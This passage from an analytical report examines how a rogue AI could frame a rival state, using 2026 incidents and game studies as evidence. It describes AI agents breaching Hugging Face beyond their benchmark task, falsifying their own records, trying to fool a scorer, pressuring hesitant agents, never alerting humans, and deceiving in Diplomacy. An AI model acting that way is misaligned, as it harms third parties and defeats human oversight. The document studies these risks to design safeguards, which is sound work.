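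Wijk and colleagues found only rare and weak signs of agents trying to hide from humans. The clearest examples were bland, misleading labels, such as calling a malicious upload a diagnostic test. Hugging Face's disclosure mentions separating real damage from "decoy activity", so some of the agents' actions may have distracted its investigators, intentionally or not. Some of the activity also passed through other people's accounts. But nobody has reported that the agents posed as another company's system or a foreign government's, and OpenAI's server name was there for Hugging Face to find.

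To frame Belmor, a rogue AI would have to remove traces like that server name and replace them with convincing evidence against somebody else. The agents' tampering with their own records suggests that an AI could do parts of this. But that tampering was much easier than forging evidence that investigators from two governments would examine, and all the falsified entries that Wijk and colleagues found were small, easily spotted tests.

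The three investigators can't be sure that they found everything. They had far too much material to read themselves, so they had GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the analysis, even though copies of that model had taken part in the attack. They noticed no lies in its work but couldn't rule them out. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their report. If rivals had to investigate an attack this complicated, each would have to trust an AI model to read the evidence, and they might not agree on which model.

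The UK AI Security Institute has recorded more direct evidence of agents using false identities. It counted 19 unsanctioned actions, some involving false identities, in 10 of 122 test runs (about 8 per cent). The rate in ordinary work could be very different, and using a false identity falls far short of framing a particular rival.

### What the agents were trying to achieve

Accounts of the motive changed as investigators learned more. In its first statement on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) said the models had been "hyperfocused" on solving ExploitGym and had broken into Hugging Face to get the answers. Hugging Face agreed in its own reconstruction, which Schneier (2026) quotes in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*. An employee who worked on the reconstruction told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

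A month later, Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents had mainly wanted to find out how the test was scored. Many already had the answers but believed that a scorer would read the record of their work and fail them for getting an answer the wrong way, so they looked for clues about how to fool it. In an AI analysis of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time, the main motive was understanding the scorer for about 60, and finding solutions or other agents' work for about 30. The researchers didn't have time to check that analysis carefully.

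The scorer the agents were guarding against didn't exist. OpenAI's version of the test checked only the answer, so by OpenAI's account, attacking another company didn't improve the agents' scores. Step 5 of the argument is about whether a rogue would gain from a fight, and this incident shows that an AI system can cause a great deal of trouble in pursuit of a gain that doesn't exist. It also suggests that the agents were poor at predicting how others would react. They misjudged a simple marking program after reading a paper about it, and two frightened governments would be much harder to predict.

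Anyone without OpenAI's records would have found the motive very hard to guess. The agents took private code and internal credentials from a company that much of the AI industry relies on, which looks like espionage. If the agents had belonged to a Chinese company, American officials might well have treated it that way, and the explanation that a test had gone wrong would have sounded like an excuse.

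Some agents showed restraint. One considered emailing a researcher to ask for access to private data, but first asked the other agents for consent. It dropped the idea after another agent objected that this would be social engineering, meaning manipulating a person to get access. Another avoided deleting or restarting Hugging Face's machines because of the ethical risk, and at least one refused to join the attack.

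These were exceptions. Of the 533 agents active on the message board at the height of the attack, more than 90 per cent joined in, often after recognising that it was outside their task. None alerted a human. Wijk and colleagues found only three to six cases of an agent considering it, and some of those agents decided that reporting wasn't their job. If defenders behaved like this, their owners could find out after everyone else that one of them had crossed a border.

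### Suspicion among the agents

The message board also had a small attribution problem, because any agent could post under any name. On 13 July, one agent admitted that it had accidentally impersonated another and triggered an action. A different agent raised the concern that a malicious agent might be impersonating another agent.

The group responded by signing some messages with cryptographic keys, so readers could check that a message came from the agent that had first claimed a name. At least 19 agents published keys and sent 429 signed messages. The system depended on agents checking the signatures, and in at least one case an agent seems to have acted on a signed message without checking it.

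Other disputes came from poor coordination. One agent asked the others to wait, found that somebody had changed the shared work anyway, and assumed that whoever did it was reckless or malicious. Another announced a risky plan, gave the others about 40 seconds to object, and went ahead when none did. These agents had similar goals and no history of conflict. Defenders belonging to Arvia and Belmor would have more reason to suspect each other and, if their owners had set them to react quickly, would have no more time to check whether their suspicions were right.

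OpenAI also found that agents didn't always distrust goals that other agents gave them. In one exchange, an agent paused because it thought running code on Hugging Face's systems would be unauthorised. Another agent set a six-minute deadline and told it to go ahead.

Outsiders can exploit the same weakness. Il Foglio's *How AI agents end up running amok (humans are to blame)* (2026) describes an agent that was working for a pro-Chinese group and accepted a false assurance that its operation was an authorised security test. The agent then searched the target network widely and collected login details.

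A rogue AI might therefore be able to frame Belmor without having to forge convincing evidence, which is the hardest part of staged overreach. It could trick Belmor's defender into stopping the cranes, perhaps by persuading it that the port's control system was hostile. Arvia would then find real traces of the defender, and Belmor's records would confirm that the defender had stopped them. This is conjecture, since the known cases involve ordinary agents and nobody has reported a defender being tricked this way.

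### Other incidents in 2026

OpenAI agents were also responsible for an incident in June involving a portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI knew about it in August but didn't report it to the Australian government until 10 September, at least ten weeks after it happened. The Hugging Face attack took much less time to explain because the victim had noticed it, made it public and kept records that matched OpenAI's. Australia is a close American ally, but a rival state that learned of a similar incident after such a delay might suspect a cover-up.

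Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured security tests, the earliest in April. Models from Google also breached outside systems during tests. As with the Hugging Face attack, people had asked the models to practise hacking, and the models reached targets that the testers hadn't meant to include. These cases are evidence that an AI system can attack the wrong target by mistake, but we can learn little from them about whether a system would choose a target to start a quarrel.

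In September OpenAI disclosed that its agents had probed US government websites during the summer. These incidents come closest to the kind that could alarm a rival, because the target was a government. But OpenAI is an American company, and it came forward. If a Chinese company's agents had done the same, Washington would have had real evidence pointing to China and a Chinese explanation it couldn't easily check, without a rogue AI having to do anything.

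No victim in these incidents is known to have publicly accused a foreign state. This is mildly reassuring about step 3, which requires victims to blame a rival or at least stay unsure who was responsible. But most of the victims were companies, which have no armies or rival states to confront. Several also learned the truth from the AI's owner, which is unlikely to happen with an AI that no one controls any longer.

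Incidents like this are fairly common. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has recorded 44 cases involving the leading companies' agents. Some agents acted against their users' wishes, while others escaped from tests or invented results. The count depends on what developers notice and disclose, so the real number is probably higher.

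### Attacks that people direct

Investigators who establish that an AI agent carried out an attack must still determine whether a person directed it. In early July, shortly before the Hugging Face attack, AI agents attacked Taiwanese government systems in twelve waves, compromising 85 accounts and taking more than 2,500 personnel files. Il Foglio says the attacker has suspected links to China, but Taiwan's government did not confirm the intrusion until mid-August and named no culprit. The attacker used open-source tools that anyone else could have used.

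Within about two weeks, agents probably working for a state attacked Taiwan, and agents working for nobody in particular attacked Hugging Face. Both groups moved quickly through connected systems and took private data. From those facts alone, the victims would have struggled to tell which attack was deliberate.

Human control is also becoming harder to define. In a Chinese group's campaign, reported by Anthropic in 2025, AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work while people chose the targets. In a more recent case that Il Foglio describes, a model failed to exploit one weakness, judged the target of little value and looked for a better one, although no human had asked it to. If a state's agent switched targets like this and hit a rival's hospital, the state would be responsible for the agent but wouldn't have ordered the attack.

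Investigators do find clues about the people behind AI attacks. Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026) describes a system that turned newly published software fixes into working attacks without human involvement. Google's analysts found it on a server that its operator had left exposed. One of its files contained comments in Russian, and the operator seemed interested in French media, entertainment and education websites.

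Comments in Russian are weak evidence, because any capable language model can write them. A rogue AI that wanted France to blame Russia could leave the same clue, though nothing suggests this happened. Google says current attack tools give up stealth for speed and leave traces that make them easier to catch, but it expects them to become stealthier. A forger would face a similar trade-off, because planting evidence carefully takes longer and defenders might notice in the meantime.

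### How well AI systems can make others distrust each other

None of these incidents tested whether an AI system could turn two parties against each other by talking to them. Research on persuasion comes closer. In June 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues reported in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* that AI had out-persuaded champion debaters and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money.

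These results suggest that a rogue AI could be good at persuading individuals, such as a contractor with access to the port or an official who already distrusts Belmor. But persuading a government to retaliate might be harder than persuading someone to donate to a cause, which costs the donor a little money and harms nobody. A decision to retaliate passes through advisers, intelligence agencies and political opponents, who might reject a message that one official found very persuasive.

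Games with secret alliances test a skill closer to sowing distrust. In Diplomacy, seven players play the great powers of Europe before the First World War. They negotiate in private and then reveal their moves at the same time, so each must decide whose promises to believe. In 2025 the media company Every had 18 language models compete in a series of games. OpenAI's o3 was the most successful, largely because it was good at deceiving the others.

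In one game, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was close to winning with the support of Claude Opus 4. The o3 model persuaded Claude to abandon Gemini by promising a four-way draw, which the rules didn't allow, then betrayed Claude and won. This is fairly close to what a rogue AI would want to do to two cooperating defenders. However, o3 deceived another language model, which could have discovered the lie by checking the rules.

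Older results show that AI can also do well against people in Diplomacy. Meta's Cicero played 40 anonymous online games in 2022, scored more than twice the average of its human opponents, and ranked in the top 10 per cent of those who had played more than one game. Researchers who later studied its messages found that it had sometimes planned its deceptions. Playing as France, it agreed with Germany to attack England and then offered to protect England.

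The game Werewolf tests whether a hidden enemy can get innocent players to accuse one another. A few players are secretly werewolves and the rest are villagers. Everyone votes each day on whom to eliminate, and the villagers lose if they keep voting out their own side. In a 2025 tournament run by the company Foaster, seven models each played 60 six-player games, half as werewolves and half as villagers. GPT-5 won about 97 per cent of its games. This figure covers both roles, so it reflects skill at catching liars as well as at lying. A defender built on GPT-5 would also have some skill at catching liars.

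Unlike a Werewolf player, a government can call in investigators, wait for more evidence and ask allies what they know. The games also reward lying and end when someone wins, so a model's willingness to deceive in them is weak evidence of what it would choose to do elsewhere. But the players are better protected than Arvia and Belmor in one respect, because they all know from the start that somebody at the table is trying to turn them against each other.

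## Response rules and channels between rivals

When the cranes stop, Arvia's leaders have to act before anyone knows who is responsible. How well they do depends largely on the rules they set beforehand and on what they have arranged with Belmor. These preparations could stop the attack from starting a fight and help the two states find the servers it came from, but they wouldn't keep a rogue AI out of the port.

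### Responses that make sense whoever is to blame

A no-regret response is worth making no matter who caused the attack. Each figure in this table is an invented score for how much better or worse off a response would leave Arvia than doing nothing.

| Arvia's response | If Belmor did it | If a rogue AI did it | If the port's software failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run the cranes by hand | +4 | +4 | +3 |
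| Disable Belmor's defender | +2 | −8 | −8 |
| Give Belmor the port's logs | −2 | +6 | 0 |

Running the cranes by hand is the only response that helps in every case. Sharing the logs would do the most good if a rogue is responsible, but if Belmor is responsible, it could use them to plan its next attack. No-regret responses, which help in every case, therefore do little about shelter, which lasts until somebody takes a risk like sharing logs. They do help against staged overreach and retaliation, because a government is under less pressure to attack somebody if its port reopens within a day.

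Smith and colleagues report that participants in RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise listed three kinds of no-regret response: strengthening the cyber defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and planning how to neutralise dangerous robots, drones and self-driving vehicles. But the participants thought the US government was poorly equipped to shut machines down on a large scale. They didn't know which systems were most at risk, and many of the robots might have come from foreign companies whose help they would need.

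These responses can still do harm. Isolating a data centre cuts off its lawful customers, and the participants wanted better estimates of such side effects. A rogue could exploit Arvia's caution by setting off easily triggered false alarms until Arvia had closed half its infrastructure. It could also target the shutdown system, since anyone who controlled it could stop every connected robot in the country. Some participants thought the shutdown switches would have to be physically built into the machines.

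Belmor might also misread Arvia's precautions. Moving military communications to backup systems looks much like preparing for war, so Arvia would be wise to tell Belmor what it was doing.

### Waiting before striking abroad

A delay rule lets a defender act immediately inside its owner's networks but requires human approval, and perhaps a minimum wait, before it does anything outside them. This prevents two defenders from doing serious damage in an automated exchange before their leaders hear about it. It also gives investigators time to find a forgery.

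Suppose investigators have a 10 per cent chance each day of discovering that a rogue forged the traces at the port, if one did. Arvia's confidence that Belmor is guilty then rises each day they find no forgery. The starting figures below come from the earlier signature example, in which Arvia retaliates if its confidence exceeds 0.8.

| Days without finding a forgery | Rogue given a 0.1 chance before the evidence | Rogue given a 0.2 chance before the evidence |
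|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.83 | 0.70 |
| 7 | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| 21 | 0.95 | 0.92 |

Waiting a week would expose 52 per cent of forgeries. If Belmor were guilty, it wouldn't escape a response, because Arvia would be more confident at the end of the week than at the start. But in the right-hand column, Arvia begins below its threshold for striking and ends above it, so a forgery that survived the week would persuade Arvia to strike when it wouldn't have done so at first.

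A few hours would be enough time for a telephone call but probably not for an investigation. Solar Sunrise took 22 days to solve, and OpenAI needed 11 days from the first recovered action to connect its agents to the Hugging Face attack.

Waiting does the most harm when an attack is still going on and Arvia could stop it only by disabling a machine abroad. A rogue AI could keep attacking through the delay, or stage a second incident to make officials abandon the rule. It could also send the approving officers so many requests that they agreed to everything.

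The United States and China may have taken a small step towards a shared rule. After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, US Treasury Secretary Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes. He added that AI should not be autonomous for major military actions. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) also cites a report by Xinhua, China's state news agency, in which Xi spoke more generally of keeping AI under human control. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* notes that China's foreign ministry mentioned no specific limits on military systems.

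Neither government has explained how the understanding would work or how anyone would monitor it, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. They would also have to decide which operations count as major. If disabling a few servers doesn't count, their defenders could still strike back in that way automatically.

A rule would be more useful if both sides believed in it than if Arvia kept it to itself. If Belmor knew that Arvia's defender couldn't strike within seconds, Belmor would have less reason to strike first. But Belmor would be hard to convince, because a software setting is easy to change and difficult to inspect.

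### Fixing a retaliation policy in advance

Striking back can't undo an attack, so a government that waits until afterwards to decide will retaliate only if it is confident enough that it would hit the culprit. A threat made beforehand might prevent the attack. In the 2020 attribution model, Baliga and colleagues find that a victim can deter attacks better if it commits to a retaliation policy in advance.

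Many American politicians and analysts have wanted a tougher policy on retaliation for all cyberattacks. A bipartisan group of senators told the president that the lack of clear consequences for cyberattacks was an open invitation to America's enemies. Baliga and colleagues conclude that a victim who commits to the best policy will retaliate more after some attacks than it would have without the commitment, but may retaliate less after attacks whose source is especially unclear.

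Restraint after doubtful evidence can give up little deterrence. Suppose Arvia could strike whenever it finds the signature of Belmor's defender, or only when it also finds the second clue from the earlier example, such as a spy's report. As before, the signature appears with probability 0.8 whether Belmor or a rogue attacked. The clue appears with probability 0.8 if Belmor is guilty and 0.4 if a rogue is. Belmor is deterred only to the extent that attacking makes an Arvian strike more likely. The last column shows this difference in probability.

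| How often a rogue stages an attack | Evidence Arvia requires | Chance of a strike if Belmor attacks | Chance of a strike if it doesn't | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One month in 20 | Signature | 0.80 | 0.04 | 0.76 |
| One month in 20 | Signature and clue | 0.64 | 0.02 | 0.62 |
| One month in 4 | Signature | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| One month in 4 | Signature and clue | 0.64 | 0.08 | 0.56 |

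Requiring the clue cuts wrongful strikes by 60 per cent whether staged attacks are common or rare. If they are common, deterrence falls by only about 7 per cent. If they are rare, it falls by 18 per cent, and there are few wrongful strikes to prevent.

Every rule of restraint helps protect Belmor from being punished for an attack that someone else forged, but it also makes a real attack less risky for Belmor, which can always blame a rogue AI. Since no AI is known to have staged such an attack, a government today has little reason to give up much deterrence. It can still delay its response, because a punishment that comes three weeks late can hurt just as much, provided the government is still willing to carry it out.

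Commitment also changes the value of better attribution. Without commitment, some improvements weaken deterrence in the model. For example, American analysts might find a piece of code that only North Korea uses and stop acting on weaker evidence. A victim that can commit itself could promise to keep acting on the weaker evidence, so the discovery needn't weaken deterrence. Even without commitment, deterrence improves if the victim misses attacks that it would otherwise have blamed on the wrong country.

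Baliga and colleagues advise concentrating threats on the adversaries who are easiest to deter, rather than the most aggressive ones. Adversaries are easiest to deter when their attacks are easy to trace or they have a lot to lose from retaliation. Neither is true of a rogue AI with hidden copies, so a threat of retaliation would do little to discourage it.

They also find that gaining a more destructive way to retaliate always helps the victim, while gaining a milder one can undermine deterrence, probably because the victim will use the mild option where attackers had feared something worse. Defenders that can disable a few servers would give governments a mild option of this kind. But a mild response is much safer when the suspect might be innocent, so the best policy for deterrence may be worse for avoiding a war by mistake.

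A forger could learn from a published policy what evidence to plant. To reduce that risk, Arvia could announce how confident it has to be before it responds without revealing which clues it checks. A fixed policy does not address the problem of shelter. A promise to strike automatically would be the worst kind of fixed policy, because the rogue would need to deceive only a machine.

### The US–China channel for AI incidents

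An incident channel lets rivals ask each other about an attack before they respond to it. At the Washington summit in September 2026, the United States and China agreed to create one. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two governments' announcements, which differ slightly.

| | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | US–China Super Intelligence Dialogue | China–US AI Dialogue |
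| Status of the talks | Established | Agreed on their establishment |
| Next exchange | By November | In November |
| Incident channel | Agreed to establish one | Agreed to establish one |

The governments had already held a first AI dialogue that month as part of their trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Bessent said on 10 November that the dialogue was meant to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He said the two countries were still establishing the incident channel, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026).

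After the Shenzhen meeting, Trump announced that he and Xi would create "joint guardrails" for AI, but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that he gave no details. It is unclear whether the separate exchange due by November took place. The Taiwanese news site UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* gave the date as 27 November. Three days before that, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described it as planned for the month. Neither government seems to have announced since then that the exchange happened or was postponed.

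The channel's usefulness will depend on details that the governments haven't published. Stephen Wu, an investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, asks whether the text defines an "incident" and who would staff each end of the channel. In *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, the Chinese commentary account Yuyuan Tantian calls for rules on how quickly each side must report, what it must share, and what happens if it doesn't.

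In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology analyst Paul Triolo suggests that an AI agent breaking into websites in either country could trigger a notification. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the channel to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. The stopped port would probably qualify under either standard. Triolo also points out that each government would first have to make its own AI companies report serious incidents. A government can't pass on a warning it hasn't received, and companies can be slow to report. OpenAI didn't tell Australia about a June incident until September.

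### What earlier hotlines achieved

President Johnson used the hotline between Washington and Moscow on 8 June 1967, after Israeli forces attacked the USS Liberty, an American intelligence ship, during the Six-Day War. He told Soviet leaders that American planes heading for the ship were going to investigate. Without that message, Moscow might have thought the United States was joining the war.

Other calls have gone unanswered. After a Chinese fighter collided with an American spy plane in April 2001, American diplomats spent hours trying to reach Chinese officials. In February 2023, China declined a call from the US defence secretary after an American jet shot down a Chinese balloon.

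Rivals also suspend channels during crises, when they would be most useful, and a rogue AI could wait for such a break. China suspended a hotline with the United States in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan. The two countries agreed in November 2023 to restore it, but contacts through it have been limited, according to UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*. Military talks on safety at sea stopped at the same time and resumed only in April 2024, according to UA.News' *US and China agree on agenda for maritime working groups in 2027*.

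Distrust can keep rivals from establishing a channel at all. When American and Chinese officials met in Switzerland in 2024 to discuss AI, the Chinese delegation dismissed American worries about runaway AI as almost theoretical and turned the discussion to export controls, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). Jake Sullivan, then the US national security adviser, said China naturally saw American proposals to limit a capability as "a trap".

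Rivals can lie to each other even over a working channel. In October 2016, the Obama administration used a line meant for cyber incidents to warn Russia about interfering in the American election, which Russia denied doing. If governments always deny responsibility, whether they are guilty or innocent, the listener can't learn anything from a denial.

A government could make its denials more informative by admitting its accidents. Suppose Belmor has admitted to half the harm its defender has caused, so that if it were guilty, it would deny responsibility only half the time. In the version of the signature example where Arvia was 0.83 sure of Belmor's guilt, a denial would lower that to 0.72, below the retaliation threshold. Reporting minor incidents might therefore be the most valuable everyday use of a channel. However, Belmor would have to know what its defender had done, and its admissions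 would give Arvia information about how the defender works. Triolo expects the channel's durability to depend on how well the two sides protect sensitive information.

A rogue AI could also use the channel to deceive. Two days after the Mumbai attacks began in November 2008, a caller posing as India's foreign minister reportedly threatened Pakistan's president with war, and Pakistan put its air force on high alert. Today's AI could imitate a minister's voice much better than a human hoaxer could. Each side would need a way to confirm who was speaking, preferably using equipment that isn't on the same network as the systems under attack.

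### Comparing evidence without handing it over

Even a reliable channel wouldn't help Arvia and Belmor find the rented servers if neither would share evidence. They could ask outside investigators to examine the evidence, but rivals may not accept the result. After the South Korean warship Cheonan sank in March 2010, killing 46 sailors, South Korea brought in experts from the United States, Britain, Australia and Sweden. They concluded that a North Korean torpedo had sunk the ship. North Korea denied this and offered to send its own inspectors, but South Korea refused to admit them. The UN Security Council later condemned the attack without naming a culprit.

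An inquiry is more likely to persuade both sides if they choose the investigators before anything happens. The investigators could show how an attacker got into the port, and perhaps that somebody had forged the traces, but they might not find out who did it. They would also see both sides' secrets, which is a serious drawback and would make them an attractive target for a rogue AI.

The port case may need much less sharing than a full inquiry would. Arvia has a list of addresses that contacted the port, and Belmor has a list of addresses where it has seen the rogue. A cryptographic technique called private set intersection lets two parties find the entries their lists have in common without revealing the rest to each other. If the rented servers appeared on both lists, the two states could take that evidence to the country hosting the servers without Arvia handing over its logs.

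A match would show that the rented servers had contacted the port, but not who controlled them, and Belmor could have rented them itself. Belmor could also try to map Arvia's network by submitting millions of addresses, so the two would have to limit the length of their lists. A careful rogue could avoid a match by renting new servers for each attack, or frame an innocent company by attacking through its machines. The method would counter shelter most directly, but it would also help against staged overreach by giving Arvia another suspect.

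### Identifiers for AI agents

The RAND participants wanted a reliable way to trace AI agents to their origin or owner. One option is a digital signature. Belmor would keep a secret key, which its defender would use to sign a record of each action, including the time and the target. Anyone with the matching public key could check the signature but couldn't make a new one. The signature would therefore be much harder to forge than the habits and code fragments that investigators usually rely on.

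A valid signature would be strong evidence that the defender acted, unless someone had stolen the key. The makers of the Stuxnet worm signed it with keys they had apparently stolen from two Taiwanese hardware companies. A rogue with Belmor's key could produce almost perfect evidence against Belmor, so Belmor would need to keep the key in secure hardware and be able to cancel it quickly.

A missing signature proves much less, because Belmor could switch off signing for a secret operation and a rogue wouldn't sign its work. Identifiers are therefore most useful for showing that a defender did something its owner is willing to admit, such as the harmless scan of the port a week before the attack.

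Belmor could strengthen its alibi with tamper-evident records. Every hour, its defender would send a neutral party a hash, a short code calculated from its records. The hash reveals nothing useful about the records, but it would no longer match them if Belmor changed them later. After the attack, Belmor could show Arvia the records for the relevant hour, and Arvia could check them against the hash. This would answer Arvia's suspicion that Belmor had rewritten the evidence after the cranes stopped, but it wouldn't rule out a second defender that kept no records.

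### What would have changed at the port

In the port example, Arvia blames Belmor because of forged traces, strikes Belmor's servers, and refuses to share its logs. The measures would affect these decisions very differently.

| Measure | Effect on Arvia's suspicion | Effect on the counterattack | Effect on the rented servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running the cranes by hand | None | Less pressure to strike | None |
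| A week's delay | About half of forgeries come to light | No strike that week | None |
| Requiring a second clue | Lower if the clue is missing | No strike in six staged attacks out of ten | None |
| Incident channel | Lower if Belmor's denials are credible | May prevent it | Belmor can pass on the address |
| Matching address lists | Points to another suspect | May prevent it | Gives the host country evidence |
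| Identifiers and sealed records | Somewhat lower | Probably not enough to prevent it | None |

The delay would matter most during the first night, because if Arvia's defender struck within seconds, Belmor's denial and the matching addresses would arrive after the damage was done. But a delay alone would leave the rogue on its servers. Of these measures, only matching the lists would let the two states make their case to the host country without Arvia giving up its logs, and the host could still refuse to act.

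The result would be different if the rogue had tricked Belmor's defender into stopping the cranes. The signatures would be valid, the sealed records would confirm the attack, and investigators would correctly conclude that Belmor's defender did it. Even if Arvia waited a month, there would be no forgery to find. To explain this, Belmor would have to admit the attack and show Arvia the false information that had fooled its defender, which would also show Arvia how to fool it again.
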